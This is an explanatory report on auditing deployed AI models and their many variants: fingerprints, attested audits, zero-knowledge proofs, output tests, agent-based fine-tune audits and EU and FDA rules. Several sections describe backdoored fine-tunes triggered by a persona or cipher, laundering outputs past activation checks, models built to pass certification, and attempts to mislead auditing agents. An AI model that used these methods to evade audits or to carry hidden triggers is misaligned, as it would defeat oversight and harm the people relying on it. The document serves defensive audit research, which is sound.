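An auditor without the key can still test whether two models are related. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, propose a fingerprint called GhostSpec for catching developers who present a modified public model as their own. For each attention layer, it uses two products of weight matrices:

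M₁ = W_q W_kᵀ

M₂ = W_v W_o

W_q and W_k produce the queries and keys. W_v produces the vectors that a head passes on, and W_o writes them to the residual stream. Re-encoding a head by scaling and reordering leaves the product of W_q and W_k and the product of W_v and W_o unchanged, because the changes to the two matrices in each product cancel.

GhostSpec then computes the singular values of each product, which measure how much the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Rotation doesn't change singular values, so a copy with a rotated residual stream should also keep its fingerprint. The auditor would first have to move any normalisation scales into the neighbouring matrices in both models.

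To compare two models, GhostSpec takes the largest singular values in each layer, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences. It also allows for layers that someone has added or removed. These are the scores against Llama-2-7B:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Copy with reordered weights | 0.9761 |
| Copy with scaled weights | 0.9761 |
| Vicuna, fine-tuned for chat | 0.9760 |
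| Llemma, trained further on mathematics | 0.9532 |
| OPT-6.7B, unrelated | 0.5025 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, unrelated | 0.0000 |

The two re-encoded copies have the highest possible score. Vicuna scores only 0.0001 less, although it answers many prompts quite differently from the original. A high score therefore shows that two models share an ancestor but doesn't show that they behave alike.

The fingerprint's design prevents it from detecting some changes. It covers only attention, so someone could replace every feed-forward layer without affecting it. Rescaling the singular values also hides their overall size. Doubling M₁ in every layer would make the attention heads focus more sharply and change the model's answers, but the fingerprint would stay the same. An auditor can learn more from a low score than from a high one, because a low score suggests that a supposed variant didn't come from the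 reference model.

### Attestable audits

Protected hardware can connect an audit to the answers customers receive. When a trusted execution environment starts a program, the chip can sign a report containing the program's hash. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for the recipient of this report. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match a program the recipient trusts, and the report must contain a random number the recipient has just supplied, which rules out an old report.

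The hash is useful only if people can inspect the program behind it. As Miller (2026) explains in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, an auditor compares the signed report with published fingerprints of public source code. Public logs store the reports, so the auditor can later check what ran on a given day.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this hardware in three stages:

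1. **Prepare.** The provider sends the encrypted model to the protected environment. A program there makes a compressed copy, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that one came from the other.
2. **Audit.** The provider loads the encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions and code. The environment runs the test and publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. Neither side sees the other's files.
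3. **Use.** Another protected environment loads the model and stops if its hash doesn't match the audit record. The customer sends an encrypted prompt and receives the answer with a signed record that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

The chip's own report covers the program it started, but the weights are loaded later, so the program has to hash them itself. Without this hash, the report would be equally valid with different weights.

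A developer could also use the preparation stage to re-encode a model. A program inside the protected environment would generate a key, re-encode the model and sign a statement that the two hashes belong to equivalent models. The auditor could then accept the re-encoded copy without seeing the key. Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated only compression, though they mention that the stage could also cover fine-tuning. For a fine-tuned model, the signed statement would prove where the model came from, but not that the audit result still applies.

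Compression has the same problem, so it is safer to audit the exact copy that customers will use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a provider could audit a compressed copy as an approximation of the full model it deploys. In their tests, the 4-bit copy scored 51.4% on a standard set of knowledge questions and a 16-bit copy 58.9%. Kadadekar found that 4-bit models can refuse far less often while their output quality holds up, which is a stronger reason for caution than the gap in scores.

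The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, and it was very slow.

| | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, unprotected | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU, unprotected | 202 | $0.12 |

Schnabl and colleagues put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but these prices make it about 48 times. The smaller figure is for the unprotected processor, so most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU. The researchers expect an overhead of perhaps five times on GPUs that support protection. Such hardware may become common for other reasons. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, which uses the same technology to hide customers' prompts.

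The auditor still has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found attacks on protected hardware. Running the audit on several makers' chips would let each party choose which maker to trust, but a flaw in any of the chips could leak the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The provider publishes a *commitment*, a short value that fixes the weights, much as a hash does. For each answer, the provider computes a proof that the committed weights produced that answer. If the proof is *zero-knowledge*, anyone can check it without learning anything else about the weights.

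Until recently, this was impractical for large models. *FlashProve*, a system described in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), now works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026) reports its overhead in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents another system and compares it with FlashProve.

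| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens per second | About 44 tokens per second |
| Proof size | 18.8 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
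| Work compared with ordinary inference | About 72 times per GPU | 41 to 50 times |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| What a proof covers | By default, one token | Every token, the sampling and the stopping point |

The overheads have different baselines, so they don't show which system is more efficient. An auditor has more reason to care about what the proofs cover. By default, a FlashProve proof shows that one token is the model's most likely next token after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, but reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

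A Sable proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proving all the answers from a service with ten million such requests a day would cost $640,000 a day. But an auditor who picks 300 answers at random pays about $19 and has a 95% chance of catching a provider that uses a different model for 1% of requests. The provider must deliver the answers before it learns which ones the auditor picked. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* that full zero-knowledge proofs are the right tool for audits on demand.

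Both systems prove the output of an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point results depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together. Sable's integer version agreed with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions in a standard text, a much larger change than re-encoding causes. The integer version is therefore another variant, and the auditor has to audit it and the provider has to serve it for the proofs to apply to the model in use.

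Every variant also needs its own commitment. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to compute one, or 27 days of machine time for 1,000 variants. Re-encoding changes the commitment just as it changes a hash, so the proof ties an answer to one copy, and the auditor still has to connect that copy to the audited model. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that one committed model is a re-encoding of another, and the developer would need only one such proof per copy. However, FlashProve and Sable prove only inference.

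Some schemes need less computation because they check only a random part of the provider's work. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), an independent project, leaves the provider's floating-point software unchanged and tests samples of its work. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit on undetected changes from a half to a tenth requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation.

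*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports an even larger speedup. Its sampled proofs for Llama-2-7B take a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older zero-knowledge system. But the proofs contain some of the model's weights and activations, which a developer may be willing to show an auditor but not the public.

### Would a rotated copy pass an activation check?

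An auditor who has the weights can use a method that needs far fewer resources. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes a scheme in which the provider keeps a record of the model's activations while it generates an answer. The auditor then runs the prompt and answer through their own copy of the model and checks that the activations match the record. The record takes up less than a thousandth of the space of the full activations. In tests, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision with 100% accuracy and no false positives.

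A rotated copy would almost certainly fail this check, even though it gives the same answers. The record consists of the largest numbers in an activation, by absolute value, and their positions. In the earlier example, a harmless prompt produced the activation (0.2, 0.9), whose largest number is 0.9 in second place. A 90-degree rotation turns this into (−0.9, 0.2), whose largest number is −0.9 in first place. *TOPLOC* tolerates "algebraic reorderings", but these change the order of the arithmetic, not the coordinates. A copy with reordered hidden neurons or attention heads would pass, because its residual stream is the same as the original's.

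An auditor with the key can fix the problem by rotating the reference model's activations before comparing them with the provider's record. The auditor can't rotate the record back instead, because restoring any one number requires all the rotated numbers, and the record keeps only a few.

Matching activations also don't prove that the audited model wrote the answer. A provider can generate text with a cheaper model and then run the finished text through the audited model to produce a valid record. Song calls this "laundering". It costs less than generating the text with the audited model, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. To catch laundering, the auditor has to check that the audited model would have chosen those tokens.

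An auditor can repeat the generation with the same random seed and compare the outputs, as in *DiFR* (2025). Because this check compares outputs, the auditor doesn't need the key to check a rotated copy. Rounding will cause a few tokens to differ even if the model is the right one. Song points out that such checks require the weights, the full prompt (including any hidden instructions) and the seed. Customers of a closed model have only their own part of the prompt.

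### Testing outputs alone

Most outsiders can judge which model is being served only from its answers. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 120 studies of the security of AI services. It found no cryptographic or hardware protection that customers could adopt against a dishonest provider without the provider's help.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets could plausibly come from the same source. The test compares the answers within each set and between the sets:

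difference = (similarity within set 1) + (similarity within set 2) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

Each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose also that the audited model answers a question "yes" 80% of the time and the service answers "yes" 50% of the time, and that both answer "no" otherwise. Two answers from the audited model then match 68% of the time, two from the service match 50% of the time, and one from each match 50% of the time. The difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the service also answered "yes" 80% of the time, the difference would be 0.

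For longer answers, the test counts the characters or tokens that match in the same position. Small samples differ a little by chance, so the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and see how often the shuffled sets differ as much as the original sets.

The reported median *power*, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%, so the chance was lower for half of the alterations tested. At the median, one test misses the alteration 22.6% of the time, and two independent tests both miss it about 5% of the time.

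*DiFR* describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor also collects answers to the prompt from a trusted copy of the model, typically 100, and ranks the service's answer among them using the probabilities the trusted copy gives them. If the models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. These queries may also look more like ordinary traffic than the same prompt sent many times, which would make it harder for a provider to recognise the auditor's queries and send them to the audited model.

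A re-encoded copy should pass any of these output tests, so they suit a developer that re-encodes every copy. A customer's fine-tune should fail because its answers are meant to differ, so the auditor needs a trusted copy of that fine-tune for comparison.

The main weakness of testing on sampled prompts is that it can miss rare behaviour. Suppose someone has altered a variant to misbehave when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts. An auditor who tests 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 1% chance of including the phrase. Collecting more answers to the same prompts doesn't help, because the variant and the audited model answer those prompts identically. Zhou and colleagues define the integrity of a service as closeness to the promised model on every input in the customer's workload, but a test on sampled prompts can only estimate the average closeness.

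### Models built to pass the audit

An audit result may be worthless even if the auditor has confirmed the file, the function and the source of every answer. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) built models that scored over 99% on an audit's test data but under 30% on new data of the same kind.

In the attack, a provider that knows the test data in advance designs training data that produces a model that does well on the test and badly elsewhere. It then trains the model honestly, commits to it and proves its score. The provider breaks no cryptography, every proof is valid, and the deployed model is the certified one. Simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reveal the manipulation. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable.

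Luck and colleagues propose that the provider commit to a model before the auditor draws new test data, so that the data is independent of the model and its training data. They prove that a model that passes such an audit has the certified property on all data of that kind, up to a small error. For example, a model whose true accuracy is 30% has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting at least half of 100 new questions right.

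Attestable audits can hide the test questions from the provider, but that doesn't help if the questions come from public benchmarks, as they did in the prototype. Even new questions can miss rare failures, because a model that misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000 can still score 99% on any reasonable sample.

The remedy is also harder to apply to many variants. If an auditor uses the same questions for 1,000 fine-tunes, a developer who learns them can build later fine-tunes to pass. Luck and colleagues' results suggest that such reuse is unsafe, so each fine-tune would need new questions. A re-encoded copy needs no new questions, because an auditor who has checked the key already knows that the copy will give the same answers as the original.

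## How can regulators cover thousands of variants that behave differently?

Regulators have to combine several methods because each one misses something. A random sample of a few hundred variants can show that nearly all are safe, but it will probably miss a single dangerous one. AI agents can inspect every fine-tune, but in a 2025 test they missed almost half of the malicious ones. Auditing the training procedure works well if every variant is trained on the same data, but each customer's fine-tune uses different data.

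EU law requires little of this so far. It treats a developer's own fine-tuned versions of a general-purpose model as the same model, and its rules on modified high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

### Why a good audit of the reference model isn't enough

An audit of the reference model's behaviour also holds for a re-encoded copy, but it may not hold for a fine-tune. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite a study in which researchers removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200. They conclude that an evaluation of a model whose weights are public reveals little about the versions other people make from it.

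In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5, a closed model, on ten examples in which it took on the persona of an "Absolutely Obedient Agent" in response to harmless requests. When a prompt later invoked this persona, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 84% of a set of dangerous requests, while the original model gave none. With an ordinary prompt, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to only 10%, so an auditor who didn't know about the persona would have badly underestimated the danger.

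Fine-tuning can weaken safety training by accident too. Egler and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. When they asked both models for ways to destroy property, using a simple cipher, the original refused and the fine-tuned version wrote a list.

### Auditing a random sample

Suppose 1% of a company's variants are bad. A randomly chosen variant then passes a perfect audit with probability 0.99, and 299 variants all pass with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, which is just under 5%. So if 299 randomly chosen variants all pass, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are bad. In general, the auditor needs at least

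n = log(δ) / log(1 − ε)

variants, where ε is the largest acceptable share of bad ones and δ is the acceptable chance of being wrong. The total number of variants doesn't appear in the formula, so 299 audits are enough for 10,000 variants or for a million.

However, 1% of 10,000 variants is 100. If only one of the 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 300 has just a 3% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 9,500 variants. Sampling can therefore show that a company's process is generally sound, but it is a poor way to find a single customer who has trained a model to help with cyberattacks.

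If one of the 299 fails, the auditor can no longer make the 1% claim. A plan that allows one failure requires testing 473 variants. The auditor has to choose the plan before starting, because otherwise they could keep adding variants until the result looked good.

These figures assume that the audit detects every bad variant. If it detects only 56% of them, the auditor needs 532 passes instead of 299. If the audit wrongly flags 1% of good variants, a sample of 299 good ones has a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so someone has to investigate each flag before drawing a conclusion.

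A simple random sample of variants also gives one with ten users the same weight as one with a million. To weight variants by use, the auditor can pick customer requests at random and audit the variants that answered them. The result estimates the share of requests that go to bad variants. The auditor can add variants that seem especially risky, perhaps using predictions like Duan's of which probes are outdated, but has to count them separately from the random sample. Auditing variants individually doesn't show which weaknesses they share, so a regulator worried about one attack breaking many of them also needs a measure such as systemic adversarial robustness.

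### When the developer chooses the sample

This arithmetic doesn't hold if the developer picks the variants that get tested. Suppose 500 of 10,000 variants are bad. A random sample of 299 would contain about 15 of them, and the chance of missing all 500 is about 1 in 5 million. But a developer who knows which variants are bad can submit 299 of the other 9,500, all of which will pass.

This can happen even if the developer is honest. It might offer the variants it made for its largest customers, which it has probably also tested the most.

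Some publishers of fine-tuned models already select in a similar way. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) examined the documentation of 300 popular fine-tuned language models. Two publishers said they had trained a model three times and released the best result. If each training run has a 20% chance of failing, the best of three fails less than 1% of the time, but a customer who repeats the training once still has a 20% chance of getting a bad model.

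To prevent this, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash of every variant before the auditor draws a random sample. The developer then can't replace a variant after learning that the auditor has chosen it. It could still leave bad variants off the list, so the auditor should also check that the models serving customers are on it, for example with signed reports from protected hardware.

### Inspecting every fine-tune with AI agents

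A company that offers fine-tuning has the customer's training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model. Egler and colleagues gave all three to an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to rate the danger of each fine-tune from 0 to 10. The agent could read the training data, question both models, test them on a set of harmful requests and write code.

The auditing agent was tested on eight malicious and five benign fine-tunes of OpenAI models, and it audited each one 20 times. The attacks were hard to spot because no single training example would look harmful to a content filter. In one attack, the training data combined harmless text with harmful text written in a cipher. The model learned the cipher, so an attacker could later ask for dangerous instructions in code. The agent read three training examples, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both the original model and the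 fine-tuned one how to make a bomb. The original model gave a confused reply, but the fine-tuned model answered the question.

The table shows how many audits of malicious fine-tunes raised an alarm at thresholds that allowed 1% false alarms or none.

| What the agent could use | Detected, 1% false alarms | Detected, no false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 0% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 18.1% |
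| Training data and questions | 20.3% | 5.6% |
| The same, plus harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| All tools | 56.2% | 6.2% |
| Ten audits with training data and questions, reviewed by another agent | 50.7% | 49.4% |

The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing a single false alarm, which amounts to a 1% false-alarm rate because there were only 100 audits of benign fine-tunes. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, detection falls to 6.2%. A company might do better with the adapted requests or the ten combined audits, which detected nearly as many attacks and only slightly fewer under the stricter threshold.

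In the first row, an agent that could only question the two models found almost nothing, because many of these fine-tunes misbehave only when a prompt contains the right persona, cipher or trigger. A regulator or other outside auditor checking customers' fine-tunes therefore needs the training data or has to rely on the company that holds it.

An audit with the training data and questions took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with $120 for the average fine-tune, but this setup detected only 20.3% of attacks. The ten combined audits would cost at least $10. Egler and colleagues don't give a price for the version with all the tools.

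Suppose a company has 10,000 fine-tunes and 100 are malicious. At the headline rates, the agent would catch 56 of them and raise 99 false alarms. Staff could probably review those 155 cases, but an attacker would have a 44% chance of evading detection, and one who was caught could open another account and try again.

Some of the false alarms had a real basis. A model fine-tuned on Kashmiri text sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't much use. The agent was right that training had weakened the model's safeguards, but wrong if its job was to detect whether the customer meant to weaken them. A regulator would have to decide whether an audit should detect any weakening of safeguards or only deliberate weakening.

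Newer agents may well do better than Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Egler and colleagues also expect improvements from white-box tools such as probes and comparisons of the two models' activations. But attackers can also adapt, for example by adding training examples that tell the agent the data is harmless. The researchers' attempts to distract the agent failed, though they think a more skilled attacker might succeed.

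### Auditing the recipe

A regulator could instead audit the process that makes the variants. Choi and colleagues call this process a *recipe*, which consists of the base model, the training data, the training method and its settings, the software, and the rules for what varies at random between runs. Two runs of the same recipe can give very different models, because the random seed affects things like the order of the training data.

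They propose that whoever runs the training publish a *recipe card*, which states how often the recipe fails. Before any training, the developer decides what score counts as a pass, what failure rate is acceptable and how many runs to make. The developer then makes all the runs, counts every failure and calculates an upper limit on the failure rate. If no run fails, the limit is

U = 1 − δ^(1/N)

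where N is the number of runs and δ is again the acceptable chance of being wrong. With 59 runs and δ = 0.1, U is 3.8%, so the developer can be 90% confident that the recipe fails at most 3.8% of the time. Five runs without a failure give a limit of 37%, which is no use to anybody.

Choi and colleagues tested the idea on models that detect false answers. They combined nine base models with four amounts of training data to make 36 recipes, and ran each recipe 59 times, for 2,124 runs. A run failed if the model's accuracy, averaged equally over true and false answers, was below 70%.

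The average score is misleading. One recipe averaged 88%, comfortably above the pass mark, but 12 of its 59 runs failed, several with scores close to guessing. Most runs scored about 97%, and almost none scored near the average.

The next table compares three rules for approving a recipe when at most 10% of its runs may fail. For the last column, the researchers applied each rule to 29 runs of each recipe, then checked the approved recipes on their other 30 runs.

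| Approve the recipe if | Approved after 5 runs | Approved after 59 runs | Approvals where over 10% of the other runs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average score passes | 27 | 27 | 48.0% |
| At most 10% of runs failed | 19 | 12 | 8.9% |
| The recipe card's upper limit is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

Bad recipes almost never passed the recipe card, but the card is strict. With 59 runs, a recipe with a true failure rate of 5% would pass at the 10% level only about four times in ten.

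The main cost is the repeated training. The last column below applies Egler and colleagues' average price of $120 per fine-tune.

| Largest acceptable failure rate | Confidence | Runs needed if none fails | Cost at $120 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 | $2,640 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | $7,080 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 | $35,880 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 | $55,080 |

Small models take far less time to run. On the researchers' hardware, 59 runs took under 7 minutes for the smallest model and about 2.6 hours for one with 14 billion parameters.

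Whether recipe cards are practical depends on how a company's variants differ. If the company trains 10,000 variants on the same data and changes only the random seed, one card covers them all. This suits a developer who diversifies for security, as long as the developer doesn't select among the variants afterwards. Ding and colleagues did select theirs from a larger pool, so their variants aren't a random sample of training runs.

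Each customer fine-tunes on different data, so each fine-tune is a new recipe. One recipe for judging answers to questions never failed in 59 runs, but when Choi and colleagues used the same training method on conversations, 20 of 29 runs failed. Every customer would therefore need a separate card. For 1,000 customers, 22 runs each would cost $2.64 million, compared with $120,000 for one run each.

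Recipe cards measure accidental failures, so they also can't protect against a customer who deliberately trains a model to misbehave. The customer's training data will produce the same misbehaviour in nearly every run, and the pass mark may not cover it. Choi and colleagues measured accuracy, and nobody has published recipe cards for refusing harmful requests or resisting jailbreaks.

An auditor can check a card without repeating all the work. If a card gives an upper limit of 3.8% and two of the auditor's first five runs fail, either the card is wrong or the auditor has seen a result that had about a 1% chance of happening. The auditor needs the training data to do this, and still can't confirm that the developer counted every earlier run.

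### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include those used in recruitment, education and law enforcement, along with certain products such as medical devices. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight.

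A later change can require a new assessment. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter its intended purpose. A customer who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

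The rule is about risk and purpose, so the amount of computation doesn't matter. Schnurr describes a retailer that starts using its recruitment system to choose existing staff for promotion, adding new data and a feature that analyses videos. That is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the system on the latest year of applications, or if the vendor swaps in a newer language model. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on such cases in June 2026.

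A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing changes in advance. Recital 128 of the Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined those changes beforehand and the conformity assessment covered them. Schnurr points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to describe their systems in the first assessment. A description as broad as "we fine-tune this model on each customer's documents" might cover thousands of variants, so the regulator should ask for evidence that the whole range is safe. A recipe card could supply some of that evidence.

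Re-encoding probably isn't a substantial modification, because the system gives the same answers. A possible exception is re-encoding that breaks a safeguard. Schnurr suggests that the guidelines should list changes to safeguards, such as filters and safety thresholds, among those that may affect compliance. If a provider relies on a probe to meet a requirement and a rotation breaks it, the system could stop complying even though the model's answers are the same. The provider could avoid this by rotating the probe too.

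According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a customer would have to use more than 10²⁵. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) instead describes the one-third figure as a presumption, with room for case-by-case judgement. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach the threshold.

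The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, the developer's own fine-tunes are part of the same model's life cycle and never new models. A developer could make 10,000 variants that behave differently, and they would still legally count as one model with one set of duties.

The compute test is easy to apply but misses important changes that use little compute. The $200 attack on Llama's safety training falls far below the threshold. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) cites the same criticism from Hacker and Holweg, who argue that techniques such as editing a model's stored facts or steering its activations can greatly change behaviour with almost no compute. Re-encoding also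 uses almost none, so a re-encoded copy wouldn't count as a new model.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing variants. For models that could cause large-scale harm, it lets a developer rely partly on the assessment of an earlier model if the new one is similarly safe or safer. To do so, the developer must compare the models on quick benchmarks, foresee no new kinds of risk, and know of no difference that would increase the risk. Because these conditions concern behaviour and risk, a re-encoded copy should easily meet them. A fine-tune with a hidden trigger could also meet them if the developer doesn't know about the trigger.

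In July 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, lists the new dates:

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
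| Listed uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. Providers of older systems therefore have a reason to avoid large updates, including ones that would make the systems safer.

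### Planned changes and type approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for medical devices that change. As Choi and colleagues explain, a manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with a new device. The plan describes future changes, such as retraining on new data, and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking for authorisation again. FDA guidance recommends that manufacturers record any change that fails its tests and not put it into use.

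This suits a company with many variants because the regulator approves the tests once and the company runs them on each variant. But the regulator has to know enough to judge whether the tests are adequate. Afdideh and colleagues cite reviews of FDA submissions that found persistent gaps in the technical details needed to judge how reliable a model is and how it has changed.

Even a planned change to one system can cause trouble in another. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital that updates a system for estimating patients' risk before surgery. The update makes the estimates more accurate, but a second system, which raises alarms on the ward based on these estimates, may now perform worse because nobody tested it with the new ones. A frozen probe can fail in much the same way when the model is updated.

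European vehicle type approval relies more on copies being alike. An authority tests examples of a vehicle type and approves the design. The manufacturer then certifies that each car it builds matches that design, and the authority checks production from time to time. If the manufacturer changes the approved design, it may have to extend the approval or obtain a new one.

Re-encoded copies fit this approach well. The regulator could approve the reference model, and the developer could use the key to prove that each copy computes the same function. Fine-tunes don't fit, because customers want them to behave differently from the reference model.

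| Rule | What triggers a new assessment or new duties | Would re-encoding trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | Risk or purpose: an unplanned change affects compliance, or the purpose changes | Probably not, unless it breaks a required safeguard |
| EU, modified general-purpose models | Compute: a customer uses more than a third of the original amount | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Behaviour and risk: the new model isn't similarly safe | No |
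| FDA planned changes | Behaviour and risk: a change falls outside the authorised plan | Not if the plan covers it |
| Vehicle type approval | Design: the product departs from the approved type | Depends on whether the approval covers the exact weights or only the function |

### Should the law regulate whoever modifies a model?

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) sets out the case for regulating downstream developers, the people and companies that modify someone else's model. These developers can make a model more capable or remove its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. If the law covers only the original developer, a single fine-tune can undo what that developer did to comply. The original developer also can't predict every change others will make.

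The objections to regulating downstream developers are mostly practical. These developers range from individuals to large corporations, work all over the world, and are growing in number. A rule that a large company can easily follow might stop a small one from adapting a model at all. Many downstream developers also know too little about the original model to judge how their changes affect its risks.

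Regulators could instead make the original developer responsible for limiting dangerous modifications. The rules would then cover far fewer companies, and those companies have more money and expertise. But they might respond by banning useful modifications, and a regulator might have no power to act if their safeguards failed. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary. They would add duties for some downstream developers if those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such duties could include testing a modified model for new dangerous abilities and reporting incidents.

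In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) object to all rules aimed at general-purpose models. The same model can write children's stories or screen job applicants, and these uses carry different risks. A rule for the model itself has to rely on properties such as size or training compute, which are easy to measure but poor indicators of harm. They would rather regulate uses and their effects. This works well for recruitment, where the employer is easy to identify and existing laws apply, but less well for a fine-tune made to help with cyberattacks, because the user doesn't intend to follow the rules.

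When customers fine-tune a model through a company's service, the evidence favours putting the main duty on that company. It sees the training data and the model before and after fine-tuning, and Egler and colleagues' tests show how much an auditor loses without the data. The company can also refuse to deploy a suspicious fine-tune or withdraw it later. A basic automated check costs about 1% of the average fine-tune's price, although a check that catches half of the attacks would cost more.

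Published weights are a harder case, because anyone can download and modify them without the developer knowing. A regulator can place duties on the people who modify the model or restrict which weights developers may publish, but it will never find many of those people. Toh and Jain favour restricting publication, but only for the most capable models. They accept that open weights have benefits, including private use, independent audits and versions for languages that large companies neglect.
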